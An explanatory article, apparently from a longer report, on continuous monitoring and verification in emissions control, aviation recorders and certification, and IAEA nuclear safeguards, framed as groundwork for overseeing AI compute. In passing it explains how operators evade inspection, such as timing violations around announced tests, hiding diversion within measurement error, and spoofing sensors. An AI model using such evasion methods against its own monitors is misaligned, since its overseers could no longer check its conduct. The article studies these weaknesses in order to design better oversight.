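# Continuous Monitoring and Verifiable Data in High-Risk Industries, and Whether They Can Work for AI

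## Trust, inspection and continuous monitoring

In industrial regulation, monitoring is the ongoing collection of measurements to judge whether an operator meets a standard. Governments use it where they do not want to rely on the operator's word. Airliners carry flight recorders, international inspectors put seals and cameras on nuclear material, and auditors test the accounts of listed companies. Since about 2020, researchers and governments have been asking whether the same methods could work for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and for the chips and data centres used to train them. Although the equipment differs greatly between fields, the vocabulary and arithmetic are similar enough to explain with one example, a factory chimney.

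### What outsiders can know about a chimney

Suppose a coal-burning plant has a permit that limits how much sulphur dioxide it may release. Its neighbours and its regulator both want to know whether it keeps to the limit. In the United States, the regulator is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency acting for it.

Outsiders can ask an operator about its own conduct, but the answer is a self-report, which they cannot check from the statement alone. American law uses self-reports. The Clean Air Act, as EPA (2015) quotes it, requires holders of the main operating permits to certify at least once a year that they comply, and to report deviations promptly, in documents signed by a responsible company official. The official vouches for the "truth, accuracy, and completeness" of the form, a phrase from the federal rules. Georgia EPD's *Title V Annual Compliance Certification*,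 a list of common mistakes, repeats the phrase and includes unsigned or undated forms among the mistakes. A signature gives the regulator somebody to hold responsible if the statement turns out to be false, but it does not help anyone find out that it is false.

A periodic inspection shows only the state of things when it takes place. For a chimney, the usual inspection is a stack test, a short measurement that EPA describes as lasting hours. According to EPA's *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance* (2009), plants must announce a test at least 30 days ahead under two of the federal programmes it covers, and 60 days ahead under the third. No official has to attend. The plant may tune its burner or change its filter bags beforehand, provided it documents the adjustment. An initial test may also be the only one a unit gets for an extended period. To limit the risk of unrepresentative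 results, EPA recommends testing under whichever normal conditions strain the pollution controls most, and tells plants not to suspend soot-blowing (the routine cleaning of heat-exchanger surfaces with steam or air) during the test. Even so, a pass shows only that the plant can comply on a date it knew in advance.

The third possibility is continuous monitoring, in which an instrument stays in the chimney and measures all the time, or often enough that a violation cannot fit between readings. The US rule for power plants under the Acid Rain Program, eCFR's *§ 75.10 General operating requirements*, requires the monitor to run whenever the unit burns fuel and to complete at least one cycle of sampling, analysis and recording every 15 minutes. Software then reduces the readings to hourly averages. The rule allows gaps for calibration, maintenance, repair and data backup, but if an hour has too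 few readings, the plant must enter an estimate by a prescribed method. Whether 15 minutes counts as continuous depends on the violation. That interval is short enough to catch a broken scrubber but too long to reliably catch a five-minute puff of smoke, and the same rule requires instruments that measure the opacity of smoke to take a sample every ten seconds.

An auditable record is complete and secure enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. A monitor does not produce one merely by running. It may display the current value and store nothing, or store everything in a file that the plant manager can edit. A tamper-evident design helps because interference leaves a trace even if nobody can prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses tamper-evident electronic seals. According to the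 IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), these seals monitor the loop of cable that holds a container shut and log every opening and closing. Cryptography protects the log.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

A monitoring scheme can have excellent sensors and still give outsiders very little information. The reason usually becomes clear when we ask what the scheme measures, who has custody of the instrument, who can read the data and how soon, and what happens after a bad reading.

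Monitoring instruments seldom measure what people actually care about. People care about their lungs, but the instrument measures the concentration of a gas, and sometimes that gas is only a stand-in for the pollutant. EPA's *Basic Information about Air Emissions Monitoring* gives the example of monitoring carbon monoxide in place of volatile organic compounds, because low carbon monoxide is taken to mean that the fuel, including its organic compounds, has burnt completely. A stand-in works only while its level tracks the pollutant's. An operator who finds a way to lower the stand-in without lowering the pollutant can defeat the scheme without tampering with the instrument.

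The averaging period also matters. If the limit is 100 units as a 30-day average, a plant that emits 90 on 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth averages 97 and complies. That may be the right rule for a pollutant that does harm slowly, but it would be a poor one for a gas that can kill within hours.

For AI, the main candidate for monitoring is compute, the processing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The other candidate is capacity, meaning the chips, data-centre power and computing time available to a developer or a state. Capacity limits how much compute they can use.

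Custody means control over an instrument or its data, including the power to alter, delay or withhold them. In the Acid Rain Program, the plant's owner or operator installs, certifies, operates and maintains the monitor. The company therefore has custody of the evidence about its own emissions, subject to the regulator's specifications. The IAEA, by contrast, sometimes shares equipment with a plant operator or a state, under written procedures meant to keep the agency's conclusions independent.

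According to EPA, this kind of monitoring serves to demonstrate compliance and to let the operator correct faults. An operator can correct faults with data that nobody else sees, but demonstrating compliance requires a reader outside the plant. If the data reach that reader late, there is time for someone to edit them, and any remedy comes late too. Where a state agrees, IAEA has its unattended instruments send their data to IAEA offices. The equipment can also report on its own condition at regular intervals, so that staff learn of a failure or tampering early enough to respond.

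When a stack test fails, the responsible agency decides, under EPA's guidance, whether a violation has occurred and how to respond. The procedure for missing readings matters as much as the procedure for bad ones, because if a missing hour counted as a clean hour, the easiest way to comply would be to unplug the monitor.

### The arithmetic of inspections and alarms

Suppose a violation lasts d days, and an inspector makes one surprise visit on a random day in a period of T days. The probability that the inspector catches the violation is d/T. If a plant switches off its scrubber for one week in a 90-day quarter, the chance is 7/90, or about 8%. If the plant does this every quarter for a year and an inspector visits once each quarter, the chance of catching it at least once is only 28%. To have a 90% chance of catching it in a single quarter, an agency would need 29 independent random visits,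 or roughly one every three days. At that frequency, the agency could reasonably install an instrument instead.

The formula d/T assumes that the inspector will recognise the violation on seeing it and that the plant cannot predict the visit. The IAEA distinguishes random inspections, whose dates are chosen by chance, from unannounced inspections, which come without notice. The formula requires inspections to be both. It does not apply to the stack tests described above, because a plant with 30 days' warning can time its violation to avoid the test, which reduces the chance of detection to zero.

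In the same formula, d should measure how long the evidence lasts, which may be longer than the violation. The IAEA calculates its own chances of detection from how often an inspection activity takes place and how long the evidence persists. If the week without a scrubber leaves traces that an inspector could find for another 23 days, d becomes 30 and the chance of detection rises from 8% to 33%. The main argument for auditable records is that a log nobody can erase extends d to the whole period, so a single visit can be enough.

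Inspectors often face a large number of items instead of a stretch of time: a year of hourly readings, say, or a store full of containers. If a fraction f of the items is bad and the inspector checks n of them at random, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of readings are bad, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad reading, and 230 checks have a 90% chance. These chances are almost the same whether there are ten thousand readings or ten million.

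For small piles, the formula slightly understates the chance of detection because an inspector does not check the same item twice. The IAEA therefore uses n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D the number of bad ones and β the accepted chance of missing them all. For 100 containers with 5 bad ones and β at 10%, this gives 37 checks, where the simpler formula gives 45. To set D, the agency divides the amount of material whose loss would matter by the amount in an average container and rounds up. The result is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty to take that much. A thief who instead takes a little from many containers leaves more bad ones for an inspector to select, but each is harder to recognise. The IAEA therefore treats the chance of selecting a bad item separately from the chance of identifying it by measurement. If measurement identifies only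 half of the bad items selected, the 63% above falls to 39%.

Running a good instrument every day is not enough, because it will also raise false alarms, which signal a violation where there is none. Suppose 100 sites each have an instrument that catches 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean days, and that there are 5 violation days a year across all the sites. The regulator would receive about 370 alarms a year. About 5 would be real, and the other 365 would be false alarms from the 36,495 clean days across the sites.

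Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 of the other records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He worried less about the cost of the false alarms than about their effect on the security officer, who would soon learn to ignore all alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

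For the 100 chimneys, catching 100% of violations instead of 99% would add one real alarm every twenty years. Cutting the error rate on clean days from 1% to 0.01% would leave fewer than 4 false alarms a year, alongside the 5 real ones. The two rates are linked, as Axelsson notes, and a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms will usually miss some violations too. Very frequent readings make false alarms more likely. An instrument that erred independently on 1% of its quarter-hour readings would raise at least one false alarm on 62% of clean days, which is one reason to average the readings before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

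A cheaper remedy is a second check after each alarm. If the second check also errs 1% of the time, and for unrelated reasons, it reduces 365 false alarms to about 4 and loses almost none of the real ones. The reasons must be unrelated because reading the same faulty sensor twice would only repeat the error. The IAEA takes this approach when a seal or camera shows something odd. The anomaly does not necessarily mean that material is missing, so the agency verifies the material itself.

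### Where the trust goes

Continuous monitoring still requires trust from outsiders. Instead of trusting the official who signed a self-report, they trust the instrument, its custodian and the body that must act on the readings.

The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out over many measurements, from systematic error, which stays the same throughout a series and can't be reduced by repeating the measurement. A probe that reads 10% low will do so every 15 minutes for years, and the volume of data may make it look more reliable than it is. The fault shows up only when the probe is compared with a known standard. Continuous monitoring therefore still requires periodic inspections, in which the inspector checks the monitor itself. The EPA, for example, lists accuracy audits of continuous monitors among the purposes of stack testing.

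The custodian's opportunities to interfere are harder to remove. Seals help, but an inspector has to examine the container and the fastening too, since someone could get in through a hole in the container and leave the seal intact. Authentication, in IAEA's sense, assures the reader that data are genuine and come from a particular device, but not that the device sampled the right gas. An operator who lets clean air in ahead of the probe gets a false reading that still passes authentication. Each safeguard also requires trusting more people, such as the seal's designer and the holder of the cryptographic keys, so IAEA has its equipment reviewed for weaknesses, in some cases by outside experts.

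Trusting an instrument instead of an operator's report can still be worthwhile, because what must be trusted is narrower and easier to test. A technician can check a sensor against gas of known concentration, but there is no comparable test for a compliance officer. Researchers have studied a separate question, how much operators change their behavior when an instrument replaces the report, in polluting plants and among truck drivers.

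The last element is a body that reads the results and acts on them, which no sensor can supply. In September 2000 EPA's Inspector General criticised the agency for issuing no comprehensive national guidance on stack tests and for overseeing state and local testing programmes too little. The Inspector General concluded that both failings had made the tests less useful for determining compliance. EPA issued interim guidance in February 2004.

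## Aviation since 1953: flight recorders, routine flight data and certification

Flight recorders grew out of crashes that investigators could not at first explain. Three de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators traced the two later losses to metal fatigue in the cabin, but only after they had raised wreckage from the Mediterranean and pressurized a whole fuselage with water until it failed.

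David Warren, a chemist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratory, heard experts discuss the Comets at a meeting. He had recently seen a miniature tape recorder, the Minifon, at a trade fair. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, he realized that a recorder in the cockpit would preserve everything the crew said up to the moment of an accident.

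Bill Schofield, who worked with Warren for a time, recalls widespread resistance to Warren's idea. In the BBC's *This little-known inventor has probably saved your life*, Warren says the laboratory's chief superintendent threatened to sack him if he caught him talking about it. Warren's boss nevertheless bought a dictation recorder for the work and entered it in the books as a laboratory instrument. Warren circulated a report in 1954. The pilots' union called the recorder a "snooping device" and, according to the NZ Herald, declared that no plane would take off in Australia with "Big Brother listening". Warren's prototype could store four hours of voices and instrument readings, erasing the oldest as it recorded. Australia's aviation authorities did not approve it, but a demonstration in London went very well.

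On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship flew into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. Investigators never established why. After the official inquiry recommended recorders, Australia became the first country to require them in the cockpit. AOPA's *Who was David Warren?* dates the requirement to 1960, although airlines took several years to equip their fleets.

In 1958 the United States began requiring data recorders, which stored instrument readings, on large airliners that flew at high altitude. Voice recorders followed in 1966 and held 30 minutes of sound, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The FAA regulates American civil aviation. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make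 rules.

### What the two recorders store

A flight data recorder stores numerical readings from sensors around the aircraft, which measure quantities such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the control surfaces. A separate unit samples each quantity at a fixed rate, several times a second for those that change fastest, and passes the values to memory chips in a crash-resistant housing. International standards require the housing to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000°C. When the memory fills up, new data overwrite the oldest.

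The first American recorders scratched five quantities, or parameters, onto metal foil: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. These can show that an aircraft dived, but not whether the pilot pushed the controls forward or a part jammed. In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s rolled out of control and crashed in the United States. Neither recorder had stored the position of the rudder, and the second investigation took more than four years. In 1997 the FAA greatly expanded its requirements, and airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record 88 parameters. Many now record more than a thousand.

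A cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, conversation and background sound. One of its microphones usually sits on the overhead panel between the pilots. The FAA explains that investigators can work out engine speed from the noise and use clicks and warning tones to time events. The recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the power goes off or someone pulls its circuit breaker. A severe crash cuts the power, which preserves the last minutes of the flight. After a lesser incident, the recorder is still running when the aircraft lands and can record over the evidence at the gate.

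### Reading the data from ordinary flights

Both recorders run continuously, but for a long time almost no one except investigators read them, and only after something had gone wrong. Routine flight data monitoring, which American airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), applies the same kind of measurement to uneventful flights. It is voluntary in the United States, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, expects it of airlines that fly aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes.

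The airline first downloads the data, usually from a quick access recorder, which holds much the same readings as the crash-protected recorder but is easier to reach. No FAA rule requires an airliner to carry a quick access recorder or requires the recorder to be crash-protected (NTSB, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

Software then tests each flight against limits the airline sets. If the airline wants its aircraft to be within 10 knots of their target speed when they descend through 1,000 feet, the software flags an approach flown 25 knots too fast as an exceedance. An analyst checks for a faulty sensor or a gust of wind before accepting the event as real.

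An analyst can learn little from a single fast approach, so analysts pool data from many flights. If 2% of approaches across the network are too fast but 9% of approaches to one runway are, the arrival route is a more likely cause than the pilots. The airline can ask air traffic control to let its aircraft descend earlier, or change its own procedures or training. Data from the following months will show whether the rate has fallen.

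Pilots had good reason to fear routine flight data monitoring more than a crash recorder, because it checks every landing they make. Airlines and unions agreed that pilots would accept the monitoring and that airlines would use the findings to correct training and procedures instead of punishing individuals. Typically only a gatekeeper, often a pilot whom the union trusts, can link a flight to the names of its crew. If the analysts need to know what happened, the gatekeeper calls the crew. In a 2001 rule, the FAA promised not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

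The FAA also may not use voice recordings to impose civil penalties or to take action against a pilot's certificate. Aviation staff can report mistakes and hazards to a confidential database, and the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* recommends the same arrangement for people who work on AI.

These promises bind only the people who make them. When the FAA proposed longer voice recordings in 2023, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared that employers would misread cockpit conversations and that crews would start to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The Independent Pilots Association pointed out that other countries use recordings in criminal cases. The FAA replied that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording, and that it has no authority over what airlines do with recorders they own.

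The bargain also leaves the airline with custody of its routine data, so a passenger or journalist cannot find out how often a particular airline lands too fast. Outsiders lose a good deal of information, but an airline that expected every exceedance to become public or lead to a fine would have a strong reason to record fewer of them.

Pooling data recovers some of what is lost through this secrecy. Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have jointly run the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. It combines radar tracks and weather records with flight data and voluntary reports from many airlines, with crew names removed. One airline may put three ground-proximity warnings near an airport in a year down to chance, but if ten airlines see thirty between them in the same place, the route itself probably needs attention. Each airline can also compare its own rates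 with the group average. Participants agree on what the programme may study, and the regulator does not use it to rank or punish them.

### How much safer it made flying

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint US government and industry body, calculated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Flight data monitoring (FOQA) spread during those years, but so did cockpit systems that warn of terrain ahead, better engines and better training in crew communication. FOQA was also voluntary, and airlines with the money and inclination to analyse their flights were probably safer to begin with. The 83% fall is therefore much better evidence for the changes as a whole than for flight data monitoring alone.

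The effect of monitoring would also be hard to detect in a careful comparison between airlines, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose an airline flies 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident per 5 million flights. Over 20 years it would expect two fatal accidents, with a 14% chance of having none. If monitoring halved the risk, it would expect one, with a 37% chance of none. Twenty years without a fatal accident would therefore be less than three times as likely with monitoring as without it, and the airline would have replaced most of its aircraft in that time.

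Airlines therefore judge the programmes by exceedances, which happen often enough to count. If fast approaches become less common after a change of route, that is good evidence that the change worked. Airlines cannot tell from exceedance data alone how many crashes the change prevented, because that depends on how closely the rate of fast approaches is linked to the rate of crashes. The case for monitoring ordinary flights is still strong, because it lets airlines find and fix specific hazards, but nobody can reliably estimate how many lives it has saved.

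### A missing aircraft and an erased recording

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. About 40 minutes later its transponder, the device that answers air traffic radar, stopped transmitting. Military radar followed the aircraft back across the Malay Peninsula and then lost it. For several more hours a satellite terminal on board exchanged brief automatic signals with a ground station, roughly once an hour. The signals carried no position, but engineers used their timing to work out how far the aircraft was from the satellite. That placed the last exchange on a long arc running into the southern Indian Ocean. By January 2017 searchers had covered 120,000 square kilometres of seabed without finding the aircraft or its recorders.

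Flight recorders are useful as evidence only if they can be found, so ICAO turned to tracking. Since November 2018, its standards have required airlines to track large airliners over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 225 km in that time, so searchers could face a circle of about 160,000 square kilometres around its last reported position. That is more than the area searched for flight 370, although the report would at least place the search in the right ocean. For newly built large aircraft, ICAO also requires a system that detects distress and automatically reports the aircraft's position at least once a minute, which reduces the circle to about 700 square kilometres. The automatic trigger matters because a crew can switch off much of the equipment used for ordinary tracking. Older aircraft do not have to carry the distress system.

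In the second case, the aircraft landed safely. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as flight 1282 climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Two days later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced that the voice recording was gone (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

The voice recorder had worked normally, but it kept only the latest two hours of sound. The crew did not pull its circuit breaker, although Alaska's manual told them to do so, if possible, once they had secured the aircraft. By the time maintenance staff pulled it, the oldest surviving sound dated from about 80 minutes after the blowout. The flight data recorder, which has a much longer memory, still had the entire flight. The NTSB could therefore reconstruct how the aircraft flew, but it could not determine why the captain and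 a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the interphone.

In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines revise their procedures so that crews would stop the cockpit voice recorder after an incident, before it overwrote the recording. The FAA issued advice instead of a requirement. In 2018 the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders. The year before, an Air Canada crew had lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco and passed over two waiting aircraft, and the recorder had overwritten the sound before the airline learned how serious the event was. Between the 2018 request and early 2025, overwriting hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations.

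The FAA estimated that 25-hour cockpit voice recorders would add no more than about $5,200 each to the cost of new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in existing aircraft would cost far more, about $580 million in equipment for 23,273 aircraft by the agency's estimate. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft types*, the FAA attributed the gap to cargo aircraft and small passenger models that the NTSB had left out.

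A US law passed in May 2024 requires 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on airliners built on or after 16 May 2025, and on existing airliners by 16 May 2030 (FAA, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*). An FAA rule of February 2026 extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft in 2027 and 2029. Europe has required them on large new aircraft since 2021.

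*FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA has again advised crews and maintenance teams to cut power to the cockpit voice recorder after an incident, so that the recording isn't overwritten. The FAA gave the same advice in 2003, and following it is still voluntary. Until 2030, many airliners will depend on someone remembering to pull the circuit breaker. A recorder with a 25-hour memory is more dependable because it keeps the recording for longer if someone forgets.

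### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX produced plenty of flight data. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Investigators recovered the data and voice recorders from both. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. New flight-control software, MCAS, relied on only that one of the aircraft's two sensors and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

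The Lion Air recorder also held data from the previous flight, when the same fault had activated the same software. That crew regained control and landed, but their written report left out important symptoms, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service. Nobody read the recorder's detailed data on the fault until after the fatal crash on the next flight.

The more fundamental failure was in certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers. Under its current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees represent the FAA inside the company. They check the work of Boeing's other engineers under FAA supervision.

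The usual defence of delegation is practical. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe* compares the FAA's roughly 400 certification engineers with Boeing's 40,000 or more engineers, and argues that the FAA could not reproduce that expertise. But the regulator then depends on the company to say which parts of a design deserve attention. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and that pilots' manuals therefore did not mention it.

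No flight recorder could have revealed this before the MAX entered service. A recorder measures what an aircraft does and can't show whether the safety analysis behind its approval was sound. Logs of AI agents have the same limit.

Flight data helped to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Airliners broadcast their position, altitude and rate of climb, and by 2019 the company Aireon was collecting those broadcasts by satellite. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA had still not grounded it on 13 March, when Canada's transport minister cited satellite data that showed similar swings in altitude on the two fatal flights. The FAA did so that same day, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

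French investigators had not yet read the Ethiopian recorders. The satellite track could not prove that MCAS was to blame, since different faults can make an aircraft climb and dive, but it was enough to justify stopping flights while investigators looked for the cause. The track was available within days because neither Boeing nor the airline held it.

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft and resumed issuing them itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. These checks would not have exposed the problem with MCAS, even if the FAA had done them on every MAX, because the software was part of the approved design.

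Government inspectors were signing the certificate for every new MAX when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, but this did not expose its missing bolts either. Factory workers had opened the door plug to repair some rivets, and someone had closed it without the four bolts that held it down. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection when the plug went back, but nobody created one. Interior panels cover the fittings in a finished aircraft, so a final check was unlikely to find the fault. On later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a routine preflight inspection to detect, until it came off.

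According to the NTSB, Boeing's procedure for removing parts had documented problems going back at least ten years. The FAA had accepted corrective actions that did not work, and its audit and records systems could not show inspectors that the same problem kept coming back across inspections.

The FAA had tried to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates in August 2023, but the door-plug accident stopped the attempt. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had based its case for the 787 on three inspections. The FAA tried again in September 2025, when it and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that the two had comparable findings over eight months. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

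Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the government's is a reasonable test of whether Boeing's are more lenient at the end of the line. It can't detect faults that both would miss, such as the one in the Alaska aircraft. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the change would free inspectors to look for defects earlier in production. There they might see an open door plug, but they will have more aircraft to watch, because the FAA has raised its limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 47.

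Inspectors also need to see what their predecessors found. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA rebuild its surveillance, audit and records systems so that they reveal recurring faults. It also recommends that the FAA keep audit records for more than five years and let inspectors consult them.

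## Nuclear material since 1957: accounts, seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have always depended on their predecessors' records, because others have already measured much of the material they check. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civil nuclear power and to check that it did not supply weapons programmes. The two tasks conflict, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can often make bomb material too. The agency therefore tracks the material through checks it calls safeguards.

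The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state first declares what material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are designed. Inspectors then check this self-reported information by comparing the operator's books with the state's reports, counting items, measuring a random selection of them and confirming that each plant matches its declared design.

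In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 sites, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian outlet's summary of its annual statement. That is about two per site, so instruments have to cover the time between visits. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

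### How much and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around how much material a state would need for one bomb and how long the state would need to turn that material into bomb parts.

The IAEA calls the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb a significant quantity. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kg in uranium below that level. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

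How quickly a state could make bomb components depends on the form of its nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds in 1 to 3 weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel would take 1 to 3 months, because the state would first have to extract it from intensely radioactive rods. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. These estimates assume that the necessary workshops already exist and the state has practised.

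The agency's traditional timeliness goals follow from these estimates. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been through a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal leaves little margin, because a well-prepared state could remove plutonium the day after an inspection and finish making bomb components before the next one.

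### The material balance

At a reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, each with a serial number. A plant that dissolves spent fuel in acid to recover its plutonium has no such items to count. Inspectors there work from a material balance, much as an auditor would check a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. It opens the year with 300 kg in stock, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and closes with 380 kg. That leaves 20 kg unaccounted for, or two and a half significant quantities. Some of it may be stuck in pipes or mixed with waste. Some may never have existed, if the plant overestimated the plutonium in the fuel it received.

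If the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the year's throughput, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. A discrepancy of 20 kg is well within that range, so it is not evidence for or against theft.

Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normal error, and the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of years without theft. It can then raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg is unaccounted for. A thief who takes 8 kg over the year raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the agency to have a 95% chance of detecting it. For the agency to detect 8 kg that reliably, the plant would need to reduce its uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03%.

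The plant could close its books every month instead. Monthly throughput is about 667 kg, so 1% is less than 7 kg, and a theft of 8 kg in a single month would have about a 33% chance of setting off the alarm. But with 12 tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with no theft would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also spread the 8 kg over a year, taking two thirds of a kilogram each month. The IAEA distinguishes this protracted diversion from abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action. It calls hiding a theft inside the measurement error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

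Large discrepancies do occur. In 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium over 25 years, about 3% of what the plant had separated. Officials later attributed much of it to waste and radioactive decay. In 2004 the IAEA nevertheless concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which it could not have done from the plant's accounts alone.

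### Seals, cameras and swipes

Seals and cameras, which the agency calls containment and surveillance, cover losses that the accounts can miss. With them, inspectors can check whether plutonium left by a route it should not take, instead of whether 8 kg is missing from 8,000. Plutonium gives off neutrons and ordinary equipment does not, so a detector at an exit can detect a few kilograms passing without measuring the plant's whole output to 0.03%.

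The method works only if the agency knows every route by which material can leave. Inspectors therefore compare the building with its design drawings, preferably during construction, while the pipes are still visible. They may find an undeclared pipe that would have let an operator bypass every detector.

In a storage facility, an inspector measures the contents of a container once and seals it. If the seal and container are intact on the next visit, the inspector can use the earlier measurement instead of taking a new one. The agency calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the seal breaks, that continuity is lost and someone has to measure the material again.

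Cameras do the same for places where operators have to move things. Lifting spent fuel out of a pool and loading it into a shielded cask takes hours, so a picture every few minutes is enough. Reviewers compare the pictures with the operator's log. If a cask appears on a day without a declared shipment, the operator has to explain it. With remote transmission, reviewers at the agency's headquarters in Vienna can check the pictures between visits.

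Even when the number of items is correct, an operator may be trying to deceive the inspectors. The IAEA lists several known methods of concealment, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors can detect dummies by measuring a sample of the assemblies. They can detect borrowing by inspecting both plants at once, or by sealing the material at the first plant until they have checked the second.

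Environmental samples pick up traces that the operator failed to clean away. An inspector wipes a wall or a piece of equipment with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The isotopes in the uranium particles show how highly enriched the uranium is. The particles can survive for years after the work has ended, but inspectors cannot tell from them how much material the site handled, and often cannot tell when the work took place.

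### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. About twice a year, inspectors visited the declared reactors and stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and in November 1990 they again found the declared material in order. The following spring, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere in the country. Inspectors found a large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Some of the work had taken place at sites Iraq had never declared, and some in buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

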